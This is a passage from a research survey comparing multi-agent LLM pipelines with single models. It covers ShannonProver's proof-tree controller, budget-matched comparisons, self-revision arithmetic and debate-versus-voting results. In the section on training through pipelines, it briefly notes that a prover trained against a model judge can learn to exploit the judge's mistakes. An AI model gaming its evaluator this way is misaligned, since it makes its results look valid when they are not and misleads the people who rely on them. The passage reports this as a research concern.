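In another test, an agent proposed the right plan four times but never carried it out, because it couldn't supply the arguments the key lemma needed. ShannonProver gives this kind of work to a program that Ma and colleagues call the proof-state compiler. After each accepted tactic, the compiler analyses the new state and lists the lemmas that apply to it.

Suppose the agent writes `call (Alossless_F _ _)`, which names a suitable lemma and leaves two blanks. EasyCrypt rejects this because it can't infer the first blank, the name of a module. The compiler works out the name from the proof state and fills it in. The second blank is a condition that may need its own proof, so the compiler leaves it to the agent as a new goal. The compiler never replaces the lemma the agent chose.

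Ma and colleagues compared agents with and without the compiler on lemmas that both had proved. EasyCrypt rejected newly proposed tactics at a similar rate for both, except on invariant lemmas, where the rate was visibly higher with the compiler, apparently because the agents tried more ambitious invariants. But agents with the compiler spent a much smaller share of their budget on runs of rejected tactics.

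### The tree of proof states

*From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a set of lecture slides, describes formal proving as a search in which the software around the model holds the list of states still to explore, the memory of failures, the rule for expanding the search and the budget. ShannonProver's search has this form. Each node of its tree is a proof state, and each edge is a tactic that EasyCrypt accepted.

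An agent extends one branch at a time and can return to an earlier state to try something else. Ma and colleagues found that agents often keep submitting variations of a tactic that doesn't work instead. The controller, an ordinary program that they call an orchestrator, therefore monitors all the branches and can start new agents.

The controller has to branch selectively, because two new branches from every state would produce 1,024 branches after ten levels. It starts another agent when EasyCrypt repeatedly rejects an agent's tactics at one state. The new agent begins at that state's parent, one accepted tactic earlier, so it can take a different route.

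Suppose agent A reaches state S1, where the goal still contains a procedure call. A replaces the call with code, which leads to state S2, and EasyCrypt rejects A's next eight tactics. The controller then starts agent B at S1, where B can apply a lemma that became unusable when A replaced the call.

The controller also responds when an agent undoes a structural step, meaning one that shaped much of the later proof. Going back that far suggests that the earlier choice mattered, so the controller starts another agent from the state the first one returned to. It doesn't do this when an agent corrects a small local mistake.

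The controller stops branches that no longer make progress or that fall behind the others. But progress is hard to measure in a proof. A tactic that splits one goal into three may bring the proof closer to completion, while replacing function calls with their code changes the goal a great deal and may ruin the proof. A pruning rule can therefore stop a branch that was about to succeed, which would waste money or lose a lemma but couldn't make the system accept a false proof.

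### Dead ends stored by state

When an approach fails, the controller records the failure under the proof state where it happened. If the controller later starts a new agent at that state, the agent receives the record and can avoid the same approach. Agents on other branches can also use the record if they reach the same state.

Storing failures by state matters because the same lemma can fail at one point in a proof and work at another. A lemma about a procedure call fails before the proof reaches the call, works when the call is exposed, and fails again after a tactic replaces the call with code. A general note such as "this lemma doesn't work" would steer later agents away from the right step, whereas a note that the lemma failed at S2 leaves B free to use it at S1.

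But the record has to be stored under the right state. A list of the eight tactics that EasyCrypt rejected at S2 doesn't help B, which starts at S1. B needs a record that replacing the call at S1 led to a dead end. So someone or something has to trace the failure back to the choice that caused it, which the agents in the Bolt Unscrew puzzles couldn't do. A tree makes this easier because it keeps every earlier state, and an agent's decision to undo a structural step is a clue to where the failure began.

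As with Reflexion's notes, the observed facts are more reliable than the conclusions drawn from them. If an agent gives up on a strategy one step too early and the controller records that strategy as a dead end, the record may keep every later agent from finishing a proof that was nearly done.

ShannonProver also keeps each agent's bookkeeping in a read-only workspace that lists the finished parts of the proof, the open goals, the earlier points the agent can safely return to, and the kinds of tactics that have already failed. Without it, an agent has to reconstruct all this from the transcript at every turn.

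### Splitting the theorem

A separate agent, the decomposer, works on the proof as a whole. It writes the intermediate games and lemmas and passes individual lemmas to the lemma prover, which runs the tree search. The lemma prover returns either a checked script or feedback on why the attempt failed. The decomposer can then revise the lemma, split it, or reorganise the whole proof.

These steps overlap. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the lemma prover works on lemmas 1 and 4 while the decomposer proves lemma 3 itself. When the attempt on lemma 4 fails, the decomposer splits the lemma into 4a and 4b without waiting for every other result. Overlapping the steps makes sense because often nobody can tell whether a split is good until someone has tried to prove its lemmas. A failure may show that a lemma lacks an invariant or that two games differ in too many ways for one step.

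Feedback can still mislead the decomposer. As Ma and colleagues point out, a failed search doesn't show that a statement is false. The decomposer has to judge whether a lemma is wrong, badly stated or merely hard.

ShannonProver's decomposer is a model orchestrator that controls the plan, and a program controls the search for each lemma.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| What the scheme is and what "secure" means | A human expert |
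| How to split the theorem and when to change the split | The decomposer (a model) |
| Which tactic to try and when to go back | The prover agent (a model) |
| Which arguments a chosen lemma needs, where the state determines them | The compiler (a program) |
| Where to start another agent, which branches to stop and which failures to pass on | The controller (a program) |
| Whether a step is valid | EasyCrypt (a program) |

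In Ax-Prover, the Lean system described earlier, Breen and colleagues use a model to hand the theorem to the prover, relay the verifier's errors, and stop when the proof passes or the attempts run out. A short loop could do all of that, and ShannonProver uses fixed rules even for the harder task of managing competing branches. Ax-Prover also leaves the prover to split the proof into steps. The prover writes a sketch in Lean, marks each unproved step with the placeholder `sorry`, and then replaces the placeholders one at a time.

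No agent in ShannonProver can declare its own proof correct. Agents propose steps, and another part of the system sends them to EasyCrypt. When a proof appears to be finished, the system replays the whole script separately before accepting it. A poorly chosen tactic or lemma can waste hours, but it can't make EasyCrypt certify an invalid proof of the main theorem.

People still have to trust the checker and the formal statement. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can reduce what they have to read. Its agents proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference code, writing about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the machine code behaves, so people have to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

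### The test on 40 lemmas

To test the tree search, Ma and colleagues ran two versions of the lemma prover on 40 lemmas. Both had the compiler and let an agent return to earlier states. One ran a single branch and resumed from the last accepted step if its agent crashed. The other could also start agents on further branches and give them the record of failures.

The single-branch and multi-branch versions both proved every procedural lemma. On invariant and game-hop lemmas, the single-branch version succeeded in 67 percent of runs and the multi-branch version in 90 percent. These are also the lemmas where agents often had to change course, backtracking at least once in 38 percent of successful runs on invariant lemmas and 43 percent of those on game-hop lemmas.

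Both versions had solved 82 percent of all runs within 15 minutes. The extra branches helped only after that, once a first branch had stalled.

If each version tried each lemma once, these percentages fit 21 harder lemmas, of which the single branch proved 14 and the tree proved 19. The five-lemma difference is small. Even if the tree proved every lemma that the single branch did, chance would produce a five-to-nothing split in one direction or the other about 6 percent of the time. These counts would also mean that the single branch proved nothing new after the fifteenth minute.

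Ma and colleagues credit the gain mainly to redundancy, since a second branch completed the proof after the first branch's agent had died. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If one agent proves a hard lemma with probability 0.67, two independent agents prove it with probability 1 − 0.33², or about 89 percent, which is almost exactly what the tree achieved. Real lemmas differ in difficulty, so two independent agents would probably do somewhat worse, and the tree's rules may account for the difference. But the experiment had no version that started a second agent from the beginning or after 15 minutes, so it can't show whether it matters where the controller starts the new agent.

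The comparison with the single-branch version also cannot show whether the memory of failures helps, because that version lacked both the extra agents and the record they receive, and no version had the extra agents without the record. If a new agent succeeds because it starts fresh, the record may add nothing. In the experiments on bugs and small code models, using notes on failures often worked no better than making fresh attempts. Storing failures by exact proof state should avoid some of the harm that vague notes cause, but this is only inferred from the design.

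### A complete proof

The larger test was ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption method that protects much internet traffic. ShannonProver first received the experts' split of the proof into lemmas. Proving every lemma once took less than a day and cost $233.65 in model calls. The 27 procedural lemmas cost $40.98, the invariant lemmas $76.99 and the game-hop lemmas $115.68. Most of the money went to the invariant and game-hop lemmas, which best test whether the split is sound.

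Next, the system received only the specification and the main theorem. The decomposer ran on Claude Opus 5, while the lemma provers used the same model as in the earlier experiments. ShannonProver completed the proof in about 5 hours for about $420, and the decomposer reworked about 20 percent of its lemmas after feedback. The system took 2 hours on a smaller scheme, MEE-CBC.

Opus 5 working alone through a command-line tool also proved the ChaCha20-Poly1305 theorem, in 8 hours. The older Opus 4.8 failed. The pipeline was 3 hours faster, but it wasn't necessary once the newer model was available. Part of the time saved may come from working on several lemmas at once. Ma and colleagues don't report what the 8-hour run cost, so we can't tell which was cheaper, and we can't tell much from a single run of each about how often either would succeed. They also say that splitting a theorem still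 depends strongly on the model's capability.

Nobody can recover how long the original proof took, so they estimate from its size that experts spent a few person-months on it. But those experts were also inventing the abstractions that shaped the proof, while ShannonProver began with a finished specification. The models may also have seen the proofs for ChaCha20-Poly1305 and MEE-CBC in training, because both are public and distributed with EasyCrypt.

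Some of the agents' proofs differ enough from the published ones that copying is unlikely. One uses the encryption invariant described above and takes 7 lines, while the human proof counts the remaining blocks and takes 23. Another takes 41 lines instead of 73. Two experts compared the agents' proofs with the human ones in no fixed order. For five lemmas, they preferred the agents' proofs on all three of their criteria: concision, readability and use of EasyCrypt's natural proof structure. The agents' proofs of invariant and game-hop lemmas still had room for improvement. Clarity matters even though EasyCrypt also accepts clumsy proofs, because a cryptographer who later changes the scheme has to understand the script well enough to repair it.

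## Does a pipeline beat one model given the same budget?

The test of ShannonProver against a single model did not show which used its budget better. Many published comparisons are even less informative because they compare a system that makes many calls with a model that makes one.

### Why one call is the wrong rival

In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A majority vote among five agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's, was right 74.7 percent of the time. After two rounds of debate, the agents were right 71.5 percent of the time. The extra samples produced the gain over a single answer, and the discussion lost about three points of it. Comparing the debate only with a single answer is misleading because discussion then seems to add 4.5 points. The vote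 also uses less compute than the debate, since it needs only the first part of the same run.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works through this example as part of a method for fair comparison. The method starts from six resources that a system can spend:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes while it reasons
- total tokens, including every prompt, role description and repeated message
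- money
- time
- independent samples
- calls to tools and verifiers

No experiment can equalise all six resources. Ten samples that run at the same time take about as long as one but cost ten times as much, so sampling looks better when time is matched than when cost is matched. Researchers therefore have to state in advance which resources they will match. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that none controlled for time, although a pipeline with parallel branches has its clearest advantage there.

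A comparison can settle some questions even when the budgets don't match exactly. If a single model scores at least as well as a pipeline on the same budget or less, the pipeline's organisation added nothing over the best use of one model. The pipeline can be credited with a gain only if it beats a single model whose budget was at least as large. If the pipeline wins with a larger budget, the comparison doesn't show whether its organisation helped.

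The arithmetic for tokens shows how large the rival has to be. Suppose *K* agents work for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers. The run costs as many tokens as

*K* · *T* + (*T* − 1) · *K* · (*K* − 1) · *r*

independent answers, where *r* is the share of one call's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With three agents, two rounds, a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers, the run uses 3,600 tokens, as much as 7.2 single answers. In an invented example with these figures, the system scores 70 percent, a single pass 60 and a vote among three answers 68. The system appears to win twice. A vote that spends the same 3,600 tokens scores 72.

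A program can't count votes on free-form text, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a different baseline, in which one extra call reads all the independent answers and picks or combines them. The pipeline and the baseline must also both have access to any outside verifier. For the running example, the fair baseline is a program that calls the prover afresh each time, keeps no notes, uses the same verifier, and stops at the same token limit.

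The compute used to design the system is also easy to miss. In a simulation where no design was truly better than the baseline, trying 20 designs and reporting the best one would have produced a false gain 24.6 percent of the time. Testing the best design on fresh questions cut this to 2.0 percent. The search and final test together used 5.8 times as much compute as the final test alone.

The other is the number of runs needed to rule out chance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, compared two equivalent set-ups on customer-service tasks. One scored 10 points higher in the first run of 100 tasks, but the two tied in the second.

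### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted results for 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies report results for both a single pass and repeated sampling, so the same multi-agent system can be compared with both in 318 cases. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 of these cases, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat repeated sampling.

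Many of the 53 wins were small, so this result is weaker than it first looks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 were too large for chance to explain easily. The 195 cases in which the multi-agent system didn't beat even a single pass may be more striking.

The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single model given repeated sampling or a matched budget, and they did not score higher in 74 percent of the 474 comparisons. The difference was within the range of chance in 268 of the 474. Of the rest, 171 favoured the single model and 35 the multi-agent system.

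The rule about spending gives similar results. In 356 of the 516 configurations, a rival that spent no more did at least as well as the multi-agent system. In 51, the multi-agent system won with an equal limit or a lower cost. The other 109 are undetermined.

The nine studies are not a fair sample of the field. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose five of them without a systematic search, and six of the nine were designed to question multi-agent systems. One study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations and has the worst average. Without it, the deficit shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. Under the statistical model, a new study could still find a gain.

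Most of the audited systems are debates or automatically designed teams, and few resemble a program that retries a proof until a verifier accepts it. The audit is a reason to compare such a program with a single model given the same budget, but it doesn't predict which would do better.

### Can a message hold more than its source?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in one agent's context, and *M* a message that the agent writes from *C* for the next agent. Then

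I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I(*Y*; *X*) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. For example, suppose an agent has shown that a bound holds for every *n* above 5, and its message says only that the bound holds. The next agent has no way to recover the missing condition.

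The result also applies to errors. A predictor that sees the full context *C* can write the message *M* itself, then reason from it in the same way as a predictor that sees only *M*. So the best possible predictor that sees *C* makes no more errors than the best possible one that sees only *M*.

The phrase "best possible" matters because a real model may use its context badly. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing *C* with a degraded version that contains only what the model effectively uses. A good message written from the original *C* can then hold more information about the answer than the degraded context does. Designers rely on this when they hide a prover's possibly misleading reasoning from the verifier.

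The argument also requires the message to come entirely from the single agent's context. It fails if another agent has read a different document or run a proof checker, because its message can then contain facts that *C* lacks. It also fails for the logic puzzle in which three agents held different clues.

The inequality has a deeper limit in mathematics. A theorem and its axioms already determine whether the theorem is true, so a prover has all the information it needs but still has to find the proof. More generally, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that a real model improves with more computation on the same information, and that talking to other agents is one way to use computation. We therefore can't use the inequality to predict whether one long chain of reasoning or several shorter ones will do better with the same number of tokens, and have to test it by experiment.

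### Results by thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the benchmarks FRAMES and MuSiQue that require several linked facts. They capped the thinking tokens of the whole system, so agents had to share the budget that a single call could use alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the models and benchmarks.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One call | Sequence of steps | Parallel roles | Debate | Several answers and a judge |
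|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because 100 tokens are too few for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single call has the highest average, but its lead over most of the teams almost disappears at the largest budgets.

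The sequence of steps is the exception, staying about four points behind. It is also the design closest to a staged pipeline, with a planner that splits the question, workers that handle the steps in order, and a final agent that combines their results. Unlike the pipelines in this report, it has no verifier and no second attempt.

A team did better in one case that the averages don't show. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 percent and the single call scored 41.9. Part of that lead came from the single call's weak prompt. The single call scored 45.5 when its instructions told the model to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering.

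The cap was also only a maximum, so a system could use fewer tokens than it allowed. With a 1,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens in a single call and 480 to 570 in a sequence of steps. The single call therefore matched or beat the sequence with about half the thinking tokens. The cap also doesn't count prompt tokens, and a multi-agent system reads more of them.

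Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only when run as a single call and 72 correctly only when run as a sequence. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the sequence's reasoning but not in its final answer, the kind of loss expected from the information argument. The single call lost the right answer in the same way in 9 of the 72, so one continuous chain of reasoning can also drop a fact.

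To test the prediction about degraded contexts, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single call stayed ahead. At 50 percent the gap narrowed, and at 70 percent the sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar crossover. The single call kept a small edge even at the heaviest level of token deletion, and it led at every level when they added irrelevant sentences.

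Proof attempts rarely contain this kind of damage. A prover's long context usually holds intact text, much of it no longer relevant, so it is more like the added sentences than the random tokens. But abandoned ideas may mislead a prover more than irrelevant sentences do, and the experiment didn't test that.

A more direct test of separate contexts runs the same workflow twice, once with several agents and once as a single continuing conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites, did this on seven benchmarks with workflows whose agents all used the same model. The single conversation was at least as accurate and was cheaper to run, because the server could reuse its earlier processing of the text. This supports using fixed steps, but it doesn't support dividing them among agents.

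### Teams that a model designs

Some systems let software choose the agents, their roles and their connections instead of using a fixed pipeline. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six such systems against self-consistency, a majority vote among five answers from one model. The tasks covered graduate science, hard mathematics, software repair and web research, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

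The vote was usually more accurate, and the automatically designed teams cost up to ten times as much. The one clear exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where teams using GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better. Teams of weaker models didn't gain, which suggests that organising models into a team helps only when the models are capable enough. This matters for proof pipelines, since they also apply strong models to problems at the edge of their ability.

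A tenfold cost is the extreme case. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates from the published costs that the typical team cost 1.6 times as much as the vote and 8.1 times as much as a single pass. The teams trailed the vote by 4.1 points on average, but this comparison favours the vote because its published scores are the best recorded across the entries for the different systems.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined how the multi-agent systems worked. AFlow tests candidate workflows to find a good one. Half of its 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is almost the same as the vote they were meant to beat. In DyLAN, agents using GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90 percent of cases, and replacing the expert roles with plain assistants raised accuracy from 53.4 to 54.4 percent. A third system had a verifier choose among candidate answers. With GPT-4o,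 the verifier chose the first candidate more than 45 percent of the time.

These teams might have lost because the benchmarks didn't suit them, so the researchers built one that should. Each of its 588 problems gives tables of share prices and a list of investors' trades. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, then name the winner. Most of this work can be done separately for each investor, so a team can divide it.

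Even here, the automatic teams rarely beat the vote. A hand-designed workflow did far better. One model call turns the problem into a structured form, and a Python program then starts separate agents for each investor, some to find the relevant prices and others to calculate. The program compares the results and picks the winner. With GPT-5, the vote solved 57.0 percent of the problems and the workflow 96.5 percent, at a similar cost. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the scores were 26.1 and 36.1 percent. GPT-4o was the exception, because it made too many retrieval and arithmetic errors for any arrangement of agents to fix.

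This is the strongest result for program control in any of these comparisons, and the expert workflow has two of the three parts in this report's definition of a pipeline. But the same researchers designed the workflow and the benchmark, which they built to reward decomposition. The workflow also had code that the single model lacked.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore attributes the result to unequal tools, crediting domain-specific engineering and outside verification, while Jwalapuram and colleagues credit the decomposition and the fixed Python control. Testing one model with the same Python program and a single continuing context would show how much the separate agents contributed.

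### A study in which agents win

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion from most of the audited studies. They tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder general-knowledge exam, with budgets up to about 20 times that of a single pass.

Their best method was mixture-of-agents, which works in layers. Several copies of a model answer the question, then each copy in the next layer reads all those answers and writes an improved one. The last layer is a single call that combines the answers from the layer before it. With four layers and five copies in each of the first three, this takes 16 calls.

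| Method | Best setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | one call | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Wunderlich and colleagues say they gained 1.3 and 2.7 points over self-consistency at a comparable budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that the budgets are only roughly comparable. The figures come from the best points on curves of accuracy against cost, and the researchers didn't match budgets for each question. The best vote used 10 calls, while the best mixture used 16, several of which also took earlier answers as input.

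The objection is weaker if more votes would not have helped, and Wunderlich and colleagues found that self-consistency levelled off at around ten answers. They measure compute by a calculated running time that includes moving the model's weights through memory, which is closer to real use than counting arithmetic operations alone.

Chance is a larger worry, because with 1,000 questions each score has a margin of error of about three points. Debate's lead could easily be noise, and mixture-of-agents' lead is borderline. Wunderlich and colleagues answer that the pattern recurs across nearby settings, a second benchmark and a smaller model. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.1 8B, neither method beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

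Even if the advantage is real, it depends on the budget. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the budget is less than about three times that of a single pass. They also studied only models that haven't been trained for long reasoning, and such training may already provide some of what the extra layers add.

Using the budget to run a better model helped more than any arrangement of agents. No configuration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53 percent, even when it used more compute than a single pass by the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 64.3 percent.

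Model size mattered more for writing answers than for combining them. Large writers with a small combiner scored 69.6 percent, while small writers with a large combiner scored 52.9 percent. The large combiner couldn't recover ideas missing from the small models' answers. This suggests that a proof pipeline should prioritize a strong prover, although a verifier does a different job from a combiner and may need to be just as strong.

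### One model revising its own work

When Madaan and colleagues introduced self-refinement in 2023, the hope was that a model could use its own feedback to improve almost any answer. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, reported the opposite for reasoning. Without outside evidence of an error, a model may have no better reason to trust its second answer than its first.

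Later results are mixed. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, self-refinement used more compute than a single pass and was consistently less accurate. In the ReTreVal experiments on competition mathematics, it solved seven more problems out of 500 than a single pass, a gain of 1.4 points. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), which the PACE audit cites, found that agents reaching consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as a model correcting itself and were no more accurate. Self-correction can therefore be a sensible choice over debate and still be less accurate than a single pass.

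A calculation helps to explain the disagreement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses it for agents that influence one another, but it applies equally to one model revising its own answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at first, *a* the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) · *a* − *p* · *b*

Revision helps only when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil, so the same revision step can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

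In Tanveer's test of different reviewers, when the solver's own model acted as critic, revisions repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 52 right ones, so *a* was about 0.19 and *b* about 0.06. At these rates, revision breaks even when the solver starts at 76 percent accuracy. On easier problems, where the solver started at 90 percent, the same rates would lower accuracy by about three points. The rates would probably change with the problems, and the estimate of *b* is rough because it rests on only three spoiled answers.

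An outside check can block bad revisions. If a proof checker accepts a change only when the new proof is valid, *b* falls to zero and revision can never lower accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same result for agents, provided the single model has the same checker. A single model can therefore get most of what a verifier adds to a retry loop. To justify its overhead, a pipeline needs another advantage, such as a fresh context, useful notes or several attempts at once.

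### Training a model for its controller

All these comparisons test an already trained model in different arrangements, which may be unfair to pipelines. Developers train current models to reason at length within one call, but may never have trained them to act as critics, planners or judges in the exchanges that a pipeline uses.

*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) describes CALM, a method that trains a model inside such controllers. Each controller is a Python program that combines a small set of modules, such as step-by-step reasoning, criticism, abstraction, debating and judging. Self-refinement, for example, consists of reasoning, criticism and more reasoning. A debate uses several turns of debating and then a judge.

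At each training step, the software picks a controller and a problem at random and runs the controller several times. Each run earns a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus small rewards for following the required format. Training then adjusts one shared model, which plays all the roles, to make the choices in successful runs more likely. The hope is that a model that has learned each module well can also use them in new combinations.

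On mathematics problems, models trained with many controllers did better across new arrangements than models trained with only one. The single-controller models adapted too closely to their own controller and got worse under others. None of the four methods tried for balancing the modules during training, such as giving each module equal weight, was best in every setting.

A pipeline's score depends partly on whether its model has been trained for the pipeline's roles. In a more extreme example from *Stronger-MAS*, two trained agents almost always failed when they swapped roles. Equal-budget tests with off-the-shelf models may therefore underestimate what a pipeline can do.

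CALM mainly compares models trained under one controller with models trained under many. To show that a trained pipeline beats a single call, researchers would have to give the single-call model the same amount of extra training and then match the budget for answering. None of the six resources in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's list covers training, so a comparison could match all of them and still give one system more training.

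Training through a long pipeline is also hard. As with Rajib and colleagues' router, one reward at the end has to guide many separate choices, and the researchers found that training often became unstable after a moderate number of steps. The reward also requires answers that a program can check, such as formal proofs. A written proof would need a model as judge, and a prover trained against a judge can learn to exploit its mistakes.

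## How does a pipeline compare with agents that debate?

Agents in a debate all have the same job and read each other's answers, while agents in a pipeline have different jobs and receive only what the controller passes on.

A debate usually has a controller too, since an ordinary program copies the messages between agents and stops after a set number of rounds. Debates and pipelines differ in how much the agents read and how the system chooses an answer. A debate returns the answer that most agents end up giving, while a pipeline returns an answer that passes its gate, even if nine earlier attempts failed.

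### What the reading costs

Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls, but they use more tokens than ten independent answers, so comparing the two is not fair. Each call in the second round is longer because the agent also reads the other four answers. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's cost formula from the last section, this reading adds the equivalent of 20*r* samples to the ten calls, where *r* is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, *r* is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 20 samples.

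Five rounds of debate use 65 samples, or 150 if every agent rereads all the earlier rounds. In the running example, an attempt passes on only one proof and one short objection.

One remedy is to keep debates small. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports that using more than two debaters gave about the same accuracy as using two but took many more tokens. Its system also ends a debate when the two agents keep swapping answers, or when they disagree and neither changes its answer. A pipeline's controller applies the same kind of stopping rules.

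### When discussion lowers accuracy

The break-even point for one model revising its own work, *a*/(*a* + *b*), also applies to debaters. Suppose a round of debate corrects a wrong agent with probability *a* = 0.3 and misleads a right one with probability *b* = 0.1. The break-even point is then 75 percent, and the agents' average accuracy falls if it starts above that. If 80 of 100 answers are right at first, the round corrects 6 of the 20 wrong ones and makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, leaving 78 right. Another round leaves about 77, and further rounds bring the number closer to 75. Agents that start at 50 percent rise to 60, then 66, and also approach 75.

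Real agents don't have constant rates, because their reactions depend on what their peers think. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined questions on which three agents first split two to one. Debate often led all three to adopt the initial majority's answer, even when it was wrong, and later rounds changed little.

The rates can also overstate persuasion, because a model may change its answer when asked again, whatever its peers wrote. If agents that are right 80 percent of the time ignored their peers and answered again from scratch, 80 percent of the wrong answers would become right and 20 percent of the right ones would become wrong. Accuracy would stay at 80 percent, and the changes would look like peer influence even though there was none. For this reason, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a control in which agents reconsider without seeing what their peers wrote.

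Debate can also make the group less accurate without changing the accuracy of any single agent. If five agents are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. If they copy one another at random until they all agree, the group is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single agent.

### Debating compared with voting

The averages from Choi and colleagues in the last section combine two models and cover only two-round debates. The table adds the results for each model and for other forms of debate. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven benchmarks.

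| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 | 63.2 |

The vote beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates did worse. The debate in the last row, where one agent collects the others' answers and writes the update, did worse than a single answer. The largest loss was on arithmetic with Qwen, where the vote scored 99 percent, a two-round debate 76 and a three-round debate 67. But a two-round debate beat the vote in 6 of the 14 pairings of model and benchmark, by less than three points each time.

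Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and adds its peers' answers to it. Suppose an agent's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same leanings. On average, three are right and two are wrong, which makes the tally 6 to 4, still 60 percent. The agent's chance of answering correctly is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In their experiments, the accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

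The model treats a message as a vote and ignores the argument in it. The case for debate depends on right arguments persuading more often than wrong ones, and the flat accuracy suggests that they mostly didn't, at least for these two small models on short questions. Proofs may be different, since an agent that points out a division by zero gives its peers something they can check.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debates favor correct answers. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, an agent adopts the majority answer 30 percent of the time. With Qwen, these two versions raised the two-round average from about 73 percent to about 76, but the plain vote scored 76.9. A third version froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and reached 82.9 percent over five rounds. This version requires knowing the correct answer, so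 it shows what a perfect verifier could add. But independent answers would also gain from a perfect verifier, since the program could return any correct one among the five.

### Shared and split evidence

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. The debate was right 56.7 percent of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 independent answers. A vote among 16 answers scored about 58.1 percent and used 13,982 tokens. The 1.5-point gap is well within chance (the 95 percent interval runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 in its favour). Voting on the five agents' first answers would have used 78 percent fewer tokens than the full debate and scored about 0.8 points lower, a difference also within chance.

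To test whether the messages mattered, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced them with answers to unrelated questions, cut or repeated to the same length. This placebo debate scored 55.0 percent, so the content of the messages added at most a point or two. After the real debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers. A system that treats unanimous answers as correct would therefore accept about seven times as many wrong answers after the debate as without it.

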